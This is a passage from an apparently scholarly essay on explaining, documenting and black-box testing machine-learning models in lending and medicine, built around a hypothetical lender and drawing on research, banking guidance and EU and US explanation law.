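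In the second task, the hospital's data contained 3,956 features, and the model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't carefully examine so many, and suggest sorting them by importance or by how much each contributes to a particular patient's score. This lets a doctor understand one patient's prediction, but a harmful rule that affects only a few patients could remain far down the list, where nobody would look at it.

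Some data isn't suited to simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that a linear model with five to ten features, like those Rudin and Berk Ustun designed for medical scoring, would be useless for classifying text. They instead propose LIME, a post-hoc explanation method that works with any classifier. LIME alters an input in many small ways, measures how the outputs change, and fits a simple model that approximates the opaque one for inputs close to the original. The simple model shows the user which words or parts of an image most influenced the output.

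Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models whose important features they already knew, and its explanations recovered more than 90 percent of those features. That is a good result, but it is consistent with Rudin's warning because the explanations still left some features out.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to test whether people could recognise a bad model. They deliberately trained a bad one to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

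The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's answers. Eight answers were right, but the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the parts the model had relied on, and answered the same questions.

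| Students out of 27 | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

The explanations clearly helped the students see what the model was doing, but the evidence about trust is weaker. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They also did not show the students a sound model for comparison, so explanations might have reduced trust in a good model too. The fault was unusually easy to recognise, because everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. Later experiments with less obvious faults have had less encouraging results.

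Another experiment by the same team provides better evidence because it compared people's choices with the models' performance on new material. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages contained clues, such as authors' names, that would be useless elsewhere. The researchers trained a second version after removing many of these clues by hand, and tested both on web pages about the same subjects.

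| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| After removing misleading clues | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the held-out messages would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of both classifiers to online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. The workers were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages. In another experiment, workers read explanations of the original classifier and marked words that seemed irrelevant to the subject, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

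A more varied test set would also have exposed the problem, as the web pages did, but somebody has to suspect a problem before collecting such a test set. The explanations, which used only the original messages, gave people without technical training a reason to be suspicious.

### Why intuition can catch what a test misses

Intuition works in these cases because people know things that the training data doesn't contain. None of the 46 features in the pneumonia data recorded what treatment a patient received, but doctors know that hospitals treat asthmatics with special care. The 20 photographs could not have taught the model that wolves also live in places without snow. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same gaps, so more testing on such data can't fill them.

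People can also think of rival explanations for a pattern. A low death rate among asthmatics could mean that asthma protects them, that they receive better treatment, or that hospitals recorded their cases differently. These explanations all fit the same figures but have different consequences for whom to admit. Someone who knows how hospitals work can list them and suggest how to choose between them, for instance by checking which patients went to intensive care.

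Social scientists use a similar check on questionnaires and other measures. A measure has face validity if it appears, to people who understand the subject, to measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, a depression questionnaire with questions about sleep and hopelessness has face validity. The check takes little time or money, but researchers treat it as weak evidence on its own because a questionnaire that looks sensible may measure something else, such as how willing people are to complain.

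The same limitation applies to a model's rules. Experts have good reason to investigate a rule that looks wrong, as the asthma case shows. Looking right is much weaker evidence for a rule, because experts can find a false theory plausible, as surgeons did with radical mastectomy. Selbst and Barocas argue that intuition can pick out obviously good and obviously bad rules but can't judge the merely strange ones, which include some of the most valuable patterns that machine learning finds.

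### What an explanation can't reveal by itself

Suppose Northfield's model predicts that an applicant will default, and an explanation attributes this prediction mainly to her short time at her address. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that the explanation can't help a loan officer tell whether the prediction is wrong unless the officer has some intuition about lending. They use "intuition" broadly, to include any knowledge or expectation about the task, correct or not.

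Their argument separates three things that a person might want to know about a case x. One is the correct answer, t(x), which here is whether the applicant would default. Another is the model's answer, m(x). The last is whether the model is wrong:

z(x) = 1 if m(x) ≠ t(x), and 0 otherwise

The loan officer has her own estimate of each. Chen and colleagues draw these quantities in a causal diagram, whose arrows show what influences what. The case and the model determine the model's answer. They also determine the explanation, since methods like LIME use only the model and its responses to inputs. The officer's estimates depend on the case, her intuitions and whatever else she can see. If she sees the model's answer, she no longer has to estimate it, so the diagram changes.

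Two theorems follow from the diagram. If the officer can't see the model's answer, an explanation can help her predict it. If she can see it, an explanation E tells her nothing more about whether it is correct:

P(t(x) | x, m, E) = P(t(x) | x, m)

The equation means that, for someone who already has the case and the model, the explanation does not change how likely any answer is to be correct. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort articles by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects those letters with the sports category, but not whether the connection is right.

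People can make that judgement because they know what basketball is. Chen and colleagues describe two ways this knowledge helps. It lets people judge relevance, which is whether the model uses appropriate information, as the students did when they saw that the wolf model relied on snow. It also lets them judge mechanism, which is whether the information affects the answer in a sensible way. Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, but doctors could see that the model had its effect backwards.

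The theorems apply to judgements about single cases and depend heavily on their assumptions. One assumption is that the explanation comes from the model alone. Another is that the model already gives the best answer its information allows, so the explanation can't contain a clue that the model failed to use. The first assumption no longer holds if developers add information about real outcomes. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest telling users that the model is 90 percent accurate when it relies heavily on a particular word. Even a person with no intuition about the task could use that figure to decide how far to trust an answer. The theorems therefore show that an explanation needs to be combined with knowledge from outside the model, but a track record can supply some of that knowledge as well as an expert can.

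### How intuition changed people's answers

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment, though they say it does not directly prove their theorems. They recruited 242 people online and asked each to judge whether eight imaginary people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's age and education, a model's prediction, and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features as more important. The researchers invented the predictions and explanations to control how well these fitted people's expectations.

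The researchers showed 106 of the participants the labels "feature A" and "feature B" instead of "age" and "education", so these participants could not apply their own knowledge. They agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the 136 who saw the real labels.

Seventy of the 136 said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The researchers looked at how often these 70 agreed with different combinations of prediction and explanation. Every profile described either someone in their twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties who had only been to middle school.

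| Model's prediction | Feature highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The better-educated person earns more | Education | 90.7% |
| The better-educated person earns more | Age | 83.6% |
| The better-educated person earns less | Age | 25.0% |
| The better-educated person earns less | Education | 22.1% |

Only the top two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are the same. In the second row, the model might predict a high income for a 24-year-old and give her youth as the reason. This made no sense to people who believed that income rises with age, and it reduced their agreement by about seven percentage points. But more than four in five answers still agreed with the model. When the prediction itself contradicted people's expectations, agreement fell by more than 65 points. Participants seem to have judged the model mostly by whether its prediction matched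 their expectations, and only slightly by whether its reason made sense.

This matters for expert review, which is most useful when a model gives a believable answer for a bad reason. But the participants were not experts, and they typically spent about three minutes on the whole task. The experiment also measured agreement rather than accuracy, since the imaginary people had no real incomes. It shows that intuition affects whether people accept a model's output, but not that intuition improves their decisions.

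### Expert challenge in American banking

American bank supervisors have long asked for expert scrutiny of models, and they expect a more disciplined review than asking whether a rule feels right. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with another regulator, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle. It called for objective, informed people to analyse a model critically, identify its limitations and bring about changes. These people need competence, an incentive to find faults and enough influence for the bank to listen to them.

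The 2011 guidance recommended that most of this work go to staff who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. They were to check that the judgements behind its design were well informed and consistent with published research and sound industry practice. Before approving the address rule, a reviewer at Northfield would have to look at the evidence for using that feature, even if the rule seemed plausible to her. Banks were also to compare predictions with outcomes and review every model at least once a year.

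The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's revised version still calls for effective challenge by objective experts with the independence and standing to change things. It also advises banks to consider whether a model's results are reasonable and appropriate when comparing those results with outcomes. But it gives banks more flexibility. They can decide how often to validate a model according to its risk. They can examine the theory behind it where that is useful, and otherwise rely on measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. Although the guidance is non-binding, supervisors may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

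The revised guidance also recommends checking the experts. Where a model's design depends heavily on expert judgement, banks can compare its predictions with real outcomes to find out how good that judgement was. Northfield could check its reviewers in the same way by recording which rules they objected to and why, then later testing whether the model had made more mistakes about the approved applicants those rules affected.

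The revised guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). KPMG's summary, *Model Risk Management* (2026), reports that the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including these two types. For now, the Federal Reserve leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them through the bank's existing risk management.

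## The view that justification lies in how the model was made and used

A reviewer who reads the address rule can tell Northfield that it looks wrong, but she can't learn from the model why the rule is there. The developers might know, because they chose the records, can find out what the clerks did with empty boxes, and remember which other features they tried. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to record the choices behind a model so that others can judge those choices.

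They think anyone judging the decisions needs to understand the values and constraints that shaped the project, how these entered the model, and how the model's outputs become decisions.

### Northfield's choices

A lender might want to have every loan repaid, to make as much profit as possible, or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. It might want to avoid any risk of trouble with regulators, or to do as much as it can without being penalized. Different aims lead to different models. Suppose one applicant has a 10 percent chance of defaulting on a loan that would earn Northfield $500 if repaid. Another has a 25 percent chance of defaulting on a high-interest loan that would earn $2,000. Either default would cost $4,000.

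First loan: 0.90 × $500 − 0.10 × $4,000 = $50

Second loan: 0.75 × $2,000 − 0.25 × $4,000 = $500

A model that predicts default ranks the first applicant higher, while a model that predicts profit ranks the second higher, even though the second is two and a half times as likely to default. Both models could be equally accurate, so accuracy is not a reason to choose one target over the other.

Constraints affect the data too. More data costs money and can intrude on people's privacy, and a firm may not find staff who understand both lending and machine learning. Selbst and Barocas observe that traditional credit scorers tend not to pay for the data they would need to make predictions about people on the margins of society. Suppose Northfield could have bought records of rent payments for $6 an applicant and decided against it. Its model would then treat a woman who has never borrowed but has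 always paid her rent on time like someone with no history. Nobody could discover this decision by reading the model, because it contains no trace of a feature that its developers never gave it.

The cut-off also depends on what the lender values. If a repaid loan earns g and a default costs l, Northfield breaks even on an applicant whose chance of default, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × g = p × l, which gives p = g ÷ (g + l)

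With g at $1,000 and l at $4,000, p is 20 percent, which is Northfield's cut-off. But this calculation counts only Northfield's money. Suppose the lender also counted the harm of turning away a reliable borrower, and valued it at $500. Lending to someone who repays would then be worth $1,500, and the break-even point would rise to 1,500 ÷ 5,500, or about 27 percent. Northfield refuses applicants whose risk of default is between 20 and 27 percent because somebody left that harm out of the calculation.

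The last set of choices concerns how staff use the score. Besides sending borderline cases to a loan officer, the lender could, as Selbst and Barocas suggest, have a person review applicants whom the model can't score with confidence, especially where the model would otherwise automatically reject members of a legally protected group. An outsider would also want to know how the lender trains its officers to use the score and how much discretion they have.

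These choices can matter more than the model. Chicago's police had a list of the 400 people predicted to be most likely to be involved in violent crime over a year. According to Selbst and Barocas, the city sought funding for it by promising extra social services for those people, but only targeted them for surveillance. COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, began as a way to identify people who would need more help after leaving prison. Courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial.

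Records could partly explain the address rule. If Northfield instructed clerks to enter zero for an empty box, the rule is an accident of data entry and the developers should have caught it. If the clerks entered true figures, the developers' notes might show that accuracy fell when they left the feature out. That would explain why they kept it, but not why people who have just moved in repay their loans.

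"Why are these the rules?" can therefore be a question about the world or about the lender. Documentation mainly answers the question about the lender, and whether that is enough depends on what one wants to justify. A doctor deciding how to treat asthmatics needs to know why so few of them died, but a court deciding whether a lender acted reasonably may not need to know why the patterns behind the lender's rules exist.

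### Getting the record into the right hands

Selbst and Barocas use an imaginary lender to show how records might help in court. The lender uses social media data that predicts default reliably, though nobody can see why. Journalists find that the model disadvantages Black applicants, and some of those applicants sue. Their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with credit, and she can only answer that "the data says so". If the law required an intuitive connection, the lender would lose at that point.

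With good records, the engineer might be able to show that her team had compared two versions of the model, and that the one using social media data had the smaller racial disparity. Or she might show that more intuitive features worked just as well but were extremely difficult or expensive to measure. Selbst and Barocas think a court should hear both reasons, though they don't claim that either settles the case. They consider reducing the disparity a worthwhile aim and find cost harder to assess.

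The court needs access to the records to do that. One precedent is the environmental impact statement, which American law has required since 1970. Selbst has argued for an algorithmic version, in which developers would describe the outcome they chose to predict, the data they collected and the features they considered. They would also explain why they rejected other options and describe the likely effects of each option, including doing nothing. They would publish a draft, take public comments and then publish a final version. They would not have to disclose the model itself.

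Companies may still be reluctant to publish their strategy and values. They could instead keep the record private until something triggers access, such as a lawsuit in which lawyers can demand documents and question the developers under oath. Auditors can also use the record to decide what to test.

### Complexity as the developer's own choice

Developers may answer that they don't understand their model either. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects this as an excuse. Whoever put the system into use decided that it was fit for some purpose and must have had reasons, which other people can examine even if nobody can follow the model's calculations. Kroll calls it malpractice for a developer to simply apply a learning algorithm to some data without considering what the results should capture or what they are for.

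Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects, as in black-box evaluation. Intensional understanding comes from knowing what its makers designed it to do, and how and why they designed it that way. For the second kind, he would ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. He would also ask whether a harmful result came from one particular design or would have followed from any of the alternatives.

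Aircraft engineers already work in a way that allows such questions. They begin with properties that must always hold, for example that moving a cockpit control moves the right surface on the wing. They therefore fit several actuators, so that the others can take over if one fails. Northfield could similarly require that a higher income never worsen an applicant's score, all else being equal, and choose a type of model that guarantees this. A reviewer could check the guarantee without understanding the rest of the model.

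In Kroll's example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, because people with higher incomes tend to dress better. But clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily borrow a suit. Kroll expects reviewers to catch this problem, and he thinks a lender should reject such a model during development, however strong the correlation.

The argument is strong on responsibility, because Northfield can't excuse a refusal by pointing to complexity that it chose and paid for. Kroll's claim that no system is wholly inscrutable is true in a more limited sense than it may sound, since the reasons for adopting a neural network don't explain how it arrived at one applicant's score. He thinks people often don't need to know this, and that careful validation does more to make software understandable than a detailed account of its mechanism. He is close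 to Durán, who also counts design choices and testing among the signs of reliability.

### Whether to predict at all

The first choice is to make decisions by predicting what individuals will do. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) challenges that choice. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and basing decisions about them on those predictions. Northfield's model is an example. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems as case studies, and concluded that all eight had the same seven flaws.

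Several of these flaws are familiar from Northfield. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, as would have happened if a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send asthmatics home. Developers can rarely measure what they care about, so they predict a substitute. The training data seldom matches the people the system will be used on, and Northfield's data includes nobody that Northfield refused. Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately by any method. Technical adjustments can't remove differences in how well a model works for different groups. A proper right of appeal uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. And people change their behaviour once they know what earns a good score.

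Wang and colleagues argue that redesigning a system doesn't easily remove these flaws, and that developers should therefore have to show that it is not harmful before using it. If they are right, a project can be well documented even though it should never have been started.

A loan officer who relies on her own judgement is also making a prediction, and most of the seven flaws apply to her as well. The list therefore doesn't show that applicants would be better off with her, but it does give a lender reason to consider alternatives to prediction. Selbst and Barocas recall that, before credit scoring became popular, creditors worked with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid. Banks first adopted scores partly to avoid that expense. A lender that returned to the old practice would probably have to charge everyone more, and competitors might drive it out of business. An impact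 statement that included the option of doing nothing would at least make Northfield put such a comparison in writing.

### What a refused applicant is owed

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model for rating teachers, to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses their case to argue that people have a right to explanations from institutions that have power over their lives and that they can't reasonably avoid.

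She bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to have a say in the rules, plan their lives to meet them, and challenge mistakes. To plan, they need a causal explanation, such as what generally helps people repay loans and how the lender's rules take account of it. They also need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it, to have a say and challenge mistakes. Selbst and Barocas want developers to write down something similar, but Vredenburgh wants the people affected to receive it.

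Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is no substitute for an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for every one. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer, and they would have learned very little from a "red" score. They would have needed to know what the employers thought the test measured and why it mattered for the job.

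A right also must not place too great a burden on those who have to respect it. Personalised explanations would be too burdensome, so Vredenburgh settles for a general description of the rules, which experts could help people use free of charge. Such a description can reveal serious mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she was entitled to benefits. Anyone who knows how seasonal work pays can see the problem from a description of the rule.

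For a complex model, Vredenburgh suggests deriving the description from a simpler model that imitates it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think such imitations mislead people. LIME's simple model is accurate only for cases similar to one applicant's, so two refused applicants could receive explanations with different weights for the same features. Vredenburgh herself says false explanations are useless or harmful, so her proposal works much better for models whose rules people can state accurately in a few sentences.

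Babic and colleagues would rather ask for a justification than an explanation. They compare this to an appeals court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't investigate what actually moved the judge. On their account, an institution may use a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes benefits and harms. For an algorithm that allocates donated organs, for instance, they would examine who receives the organs.

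They add that transparency doesn't guarantee trust. Their example is an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, fully readable and fair, except that it lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Learning how it works would make people trust it less. That is right, but the example also shows why reading the rules is useful. An evaluator who looked only at the overall distribution of organs would probably never think to check for red sports cars.

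Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions can meet the demand for explanations. People want explanations so that they can judge whether a decision was fair, protect their plans and foresee wider social harm. She argues that explanations good enough for these purposes are difficult or impossible to extract from opaque systems, especially when people want to know the reasons for a decision. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. *No right to an explanation*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, denies that people have this right in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions.

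Taylor's objection damages causal explanations more than normative ones. Northfield's managers chose the cut-off, so people can ask them for their reasons instead of having to extract them from the model. Taylor's own example of the British school grades of 2020 also suggests this. An automated calculation replaced final examinations, and students from underperforming schools received lower marks because it took their schools' expected results into account. People could object as soon as they heard this, because someone had decided that those results should count.

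Zeynep Pamuk, in a paper that shares the title *Beyond transparency* with Durán's but concerns democratic control of government algorithms, examines how explanations shift power. If a child-protection agency's algorithm tells parents what they must change to keep their child, they can hardly refuse, even if the advice is to move house or seek psychiatric treatment and they can't see why. The explanation helps them keep their child, but it also gives the state more control over how they live. Publishing technical details mostly empowers the experts who can read them. Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards the public has set through politics.

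Vredenburgh, Pamuk, and Babic and colleagues disagree about how much people need to know about a model. But they all expect the people responsible for it to give reasons for using it, which existing law mostly does not require.

### What the law requires lenders to reveal

American lenders must give reasons under Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act. The official commentary on it, *Comment for 1002.9* from the CFPB (the federal regulator of consumer finance), says the reasons must be factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. But the creditor "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

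The commentary also suggests a method for choosing the reasons. The creditor takes the applicants who only just passed, averages their points on each factor, and reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average. Suppose Northfield used the old scorecard and refused someone who had lived at her address for two years, which earned her 27 points. If applicants who just passed averaged 34 on that factor, and she was closer to the average on everything else, her notice would list "length of residence". She would probably conclude that she hadn't lived there long enough, although she would have had 12 more points if she had moved there within the previous month.

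Regulation B therefore requires a lender to name the inputs that mattered most, but not to state the rules or explain why they are the rules. It partly addresses how scores become decisions. If a score falls into a "gray band" and an officer refuses the applicant after reviewing her case, the reasons given must come from both the score and the review.

European law requires more. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal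 weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the company provided nothing further, and the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision.

The Viennese court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert to specify what information the company had to give her. His list included the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information.

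According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot automatically rule out access when a trade secret is involved.

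The ruling gives people a right to learn the rules, at least as far as the rules affected them. It doesn't entitle CK to know why the company considered those socio-demographic data a proper basis for judging her credit. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, she can contest a fully automated decision and ask for a human to intervene, but she would have to work out for herself what was wrong with the rule.

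Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the organisation must state its purposes and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to them. Selbst and Barocas cite these assessments as an example of documentation that stays private but is available when needed. If an assessment indicates a high risk, the organisation must consult the data protection authority. The authorities encourage organisations to publish summaries, but a refused applicant has no right to read the full document.

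Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which an official has the final say. The explanation shows how the score was used, but again not why the model has its rules.

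An amendment to the Act has made it less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment, in force since 27 July, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is outside the chapter that sets those duties but relies on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant could use Article 86 before December 2027.

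### Records for show and careful mistakes

A lender that knows a court may read its records has a reason to write them with the court in mind. Selbst and Barocas see a similar danger in demands for intuitive explanations. Their engineer could have told the court that people tend to have friends like themselves, so applicants whose friends have poor credit are riskier. That explanation sounds sensible, but she would know she had made it up afterwards and that it might have little to do with the real reason. She could just as easily put it in a design document. Chicago's promise of social services shows that even a sincere statement of purpose is poor evidence of what an organisation will do later.

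The best protection is to ask for claims that someone else can check. A reviewer with the data and the code can try to reproduce a result such as "Leaving out the social media data widened the gap in approvals by four percentage points," but no one can test "We considered fairness carefully." Kroll wants developers to build systems so that others can reconstruct what they did, and thinks that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice too. He also recommends reviewing a system's tests alongside its code, since tests are often the most up-to-date description of what its makers wanted it to do. The expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case had a similar idea when he asked for a year of other people's scores.

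Someone still has to judge even honest records, and people will disagree about whether saving $6 an applicant was a good enough reason not to buy rent records. That judgment may still draw on the intuition that Selbst and Barocas wanted to rely on less, but the question is easier. Few people have any idea whether two years at an address should count against a borrower, whereas judges, regulators and voters often have to decide how much expense a company should bear to treat people fairly. Selbst and Barocas also expect standards to develop as common mistakes become known, until checking for them is part of doing the job responsibly.

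Documentation works only as well as the courts and regulators that read it, and they may fail in other ways. Kroll admits that information about a system's design usually exists but seldom reaches the people who need it, and that authorities sometimes have the evidence and don't act. Babic and colleagues, who want trust to rest partly on institutions, concede that institutions can abuse that trust.

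A careful process can also produce a bad model. Even if a full account of the pneumonia project had shown sensible reasons for each choice, the models would still have contained the asthma rule, which the researchers found by reading it. Kroll accepts that even careful designers can miss important facts about the world and need to measure what a system does in use. He cites a review of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Nobody had noticed this disparity before ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests.

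Kroll compares developers to doctors, whom the law punishes for falling below a standard of care and not for every bad outcome. The comparison supports using documentation to assign blame. But a careful doctor can still misdiagnose a patient, and a careful lender can still wrongly refuse a borrower. Good records can show that Northfield was not negligent without showing that its scores are right.

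Selbst and Barocas call documentation a necessary complement to explanations of a model's internals, and they regard careful validation as essential. They accept that some models will defy both intuition and documentation, though they expect many fewer such cases once developers have to keep records. If Northfield's notes show only that accuracy fell without the address rule, a court would know why the lender kept the rule but would still have to decide whether the added accuracy was a good enough reason to refuse someone a loan.

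## What queries alone can prove and what access to the inside adds

A court can't learn from Northfield's notes how often the model will be wrong about the next applicants. An evaluator can estimate that error rate by testing the model, even if nobody understands how it works. How reliable the estimate is depends on how many cases the evaluator tests, where they come from and whether they were used to develop the model.

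### What a fresh sample proves

Suppose an evaluator draws m people at random from those on whom Northfield will use the model, and compares each decision with what the person went on to do. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the error rate in her sample is likely to be from the true one:

P(|sample error rate − true error rate| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

For a margin that holds 95 percent of the time, she sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t:

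t = √(ln 40 ÷ 2m)

With 20,000 loans, t is 0.0096, so the measured accuracy of 83 percent is within about one percentage point of the true accuracy, unless the sample was one of the 5 percent for which this bound fails.

This calculation doesn't depend on the kind of model being tested, so 20,000 cases give the same guarantee for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers as for a scorecard that fits on one page. Reliabilists can fairly use this result, because a proper test is equally strong evidence for an opaque model and a readable one.

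The margin widens for smaller groups, and halving it takes four times as many people. Northfield's test set contains 4,500 minority borrowers who repaid, and the model would refuse 24 percent of them, give or take 2 points. It would refuse 12 percent of the 13,500 other borrowers who repaid, give or take 1.2 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. For a group of only 50 people, the margin is 19 points, which makes the figure almost useless.

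In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) applies this kind of bound to any property that is an average over individual cases, such as accuracy within a group or how often a chatbot invents web addresses. The bound doesn't cover expected calibration error, a common measure that compares each score with how often the outcome happens among people who get exactly that score. Evaluators can't estimate this measure from samples. Northfield could instead check bands of scores, for instance whether 25 to 30 percent of applicants with scores in that range default.

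The guarantee holds only if the cases are independent draws from the population on which the lender will use the model, and if the developers have not used them to train it or to choose between versions of it. Repeated checks also weaken the guarantee, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. If an evaluator reports figures for 20 independent groups, each with a 95 percent margin, the chance that at least one figure is off by more than its margin could be as high as 64 percent. She can correct for this by requiring 99.75 percent confidence for each group, which would widen the margin for the 4,500 minority borrowers from 2 points to 2.7.

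Northfield's test set fails the first condition because it leaves out everyone the lender refused, so the 83 percent figure could be badly wrong for applicants unlike past borrowers.

### How many queries it takes to find a rare fault

A model can have an excellent average and still fail badly in a few cases. Suppose a fault affects a share e of the test population. A single random query misses it with probability 1 − e, and m independent queries all miss it with probability

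(1 − e)^m ≤ exp(−em)

To keep the chance of missing the fault below h, it is enough to make

m ≥ ln(1/h) ÷ e

If the fault affects 1 case in 10,000 and the evaluator accepts a 5 percent chance of missing it, she needs ln 20 × 10,000, or about 30,000 queries. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same formula and applies it to a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000, which takes 2,996 queries to find with 95 percent probability and 4,606 with 99 percent. Raising the probability from 95 to 99 percent therefore takes only about 54 percent more queries, but a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

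A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 cases has about a 14 percent chance of not appearing in Northfield's 20,000 test loans. If the lender scores a million people a year, the fault will affect about 100 of them.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator recognises the fault when she sees it. One wrong refusal would not stand out among the 3,400 errors in Northfield's test set, and the asthma rule matched the hospitals' records, so it would not have looked like an error.

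An evaluator who knows roughly what to look for can do much better than random sampling. She could find the asthma rule by entering the same patient with and without asthma and seeing that asthma lowers the predicted risk. The model has 46 features, so she could also change each one in turn. She could find the address rule by entering one applicant with every time at the address from 0 to 120 months, which would give her the whole curve in 121 queries. So queries alone could have revealed part of what experts learned by reading the pneumonia model, as long as someone who knew medicine looked at the answers.

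This works less well as models become more complicated. If features interact, asthma might lower the risk for one patient and raise it for another. Even five features with 100 possible values each allow ten billion combinations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that evaluators have to rely on hunches about which inputs matter, and that their choice of inputs biases the results.

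Cen and Alur are more hopeful about choosing each query in light of earlier answers, which helps an auditor find more violations without raising more false alarms. Srivastava shows that this advantage disappears in the worst case, when the affected inputs follow no pattern that an evaluator could exploit. In that case, m queries find the fault with probability at most em, however she chooses them. A thousand queries would have at most a 10 percent chance of finding the 1-in-10,000 fault. Real faults often have a pattern, such as affecting everyone who has just moved house, so this bound is more relevant to deliberate sabotage than to ordinary mistakes.

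### Faults that are rare in testing and common in use

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's test cases and the cases it handles in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow. A driver in a snowy region would encounter snow on almost every trip.

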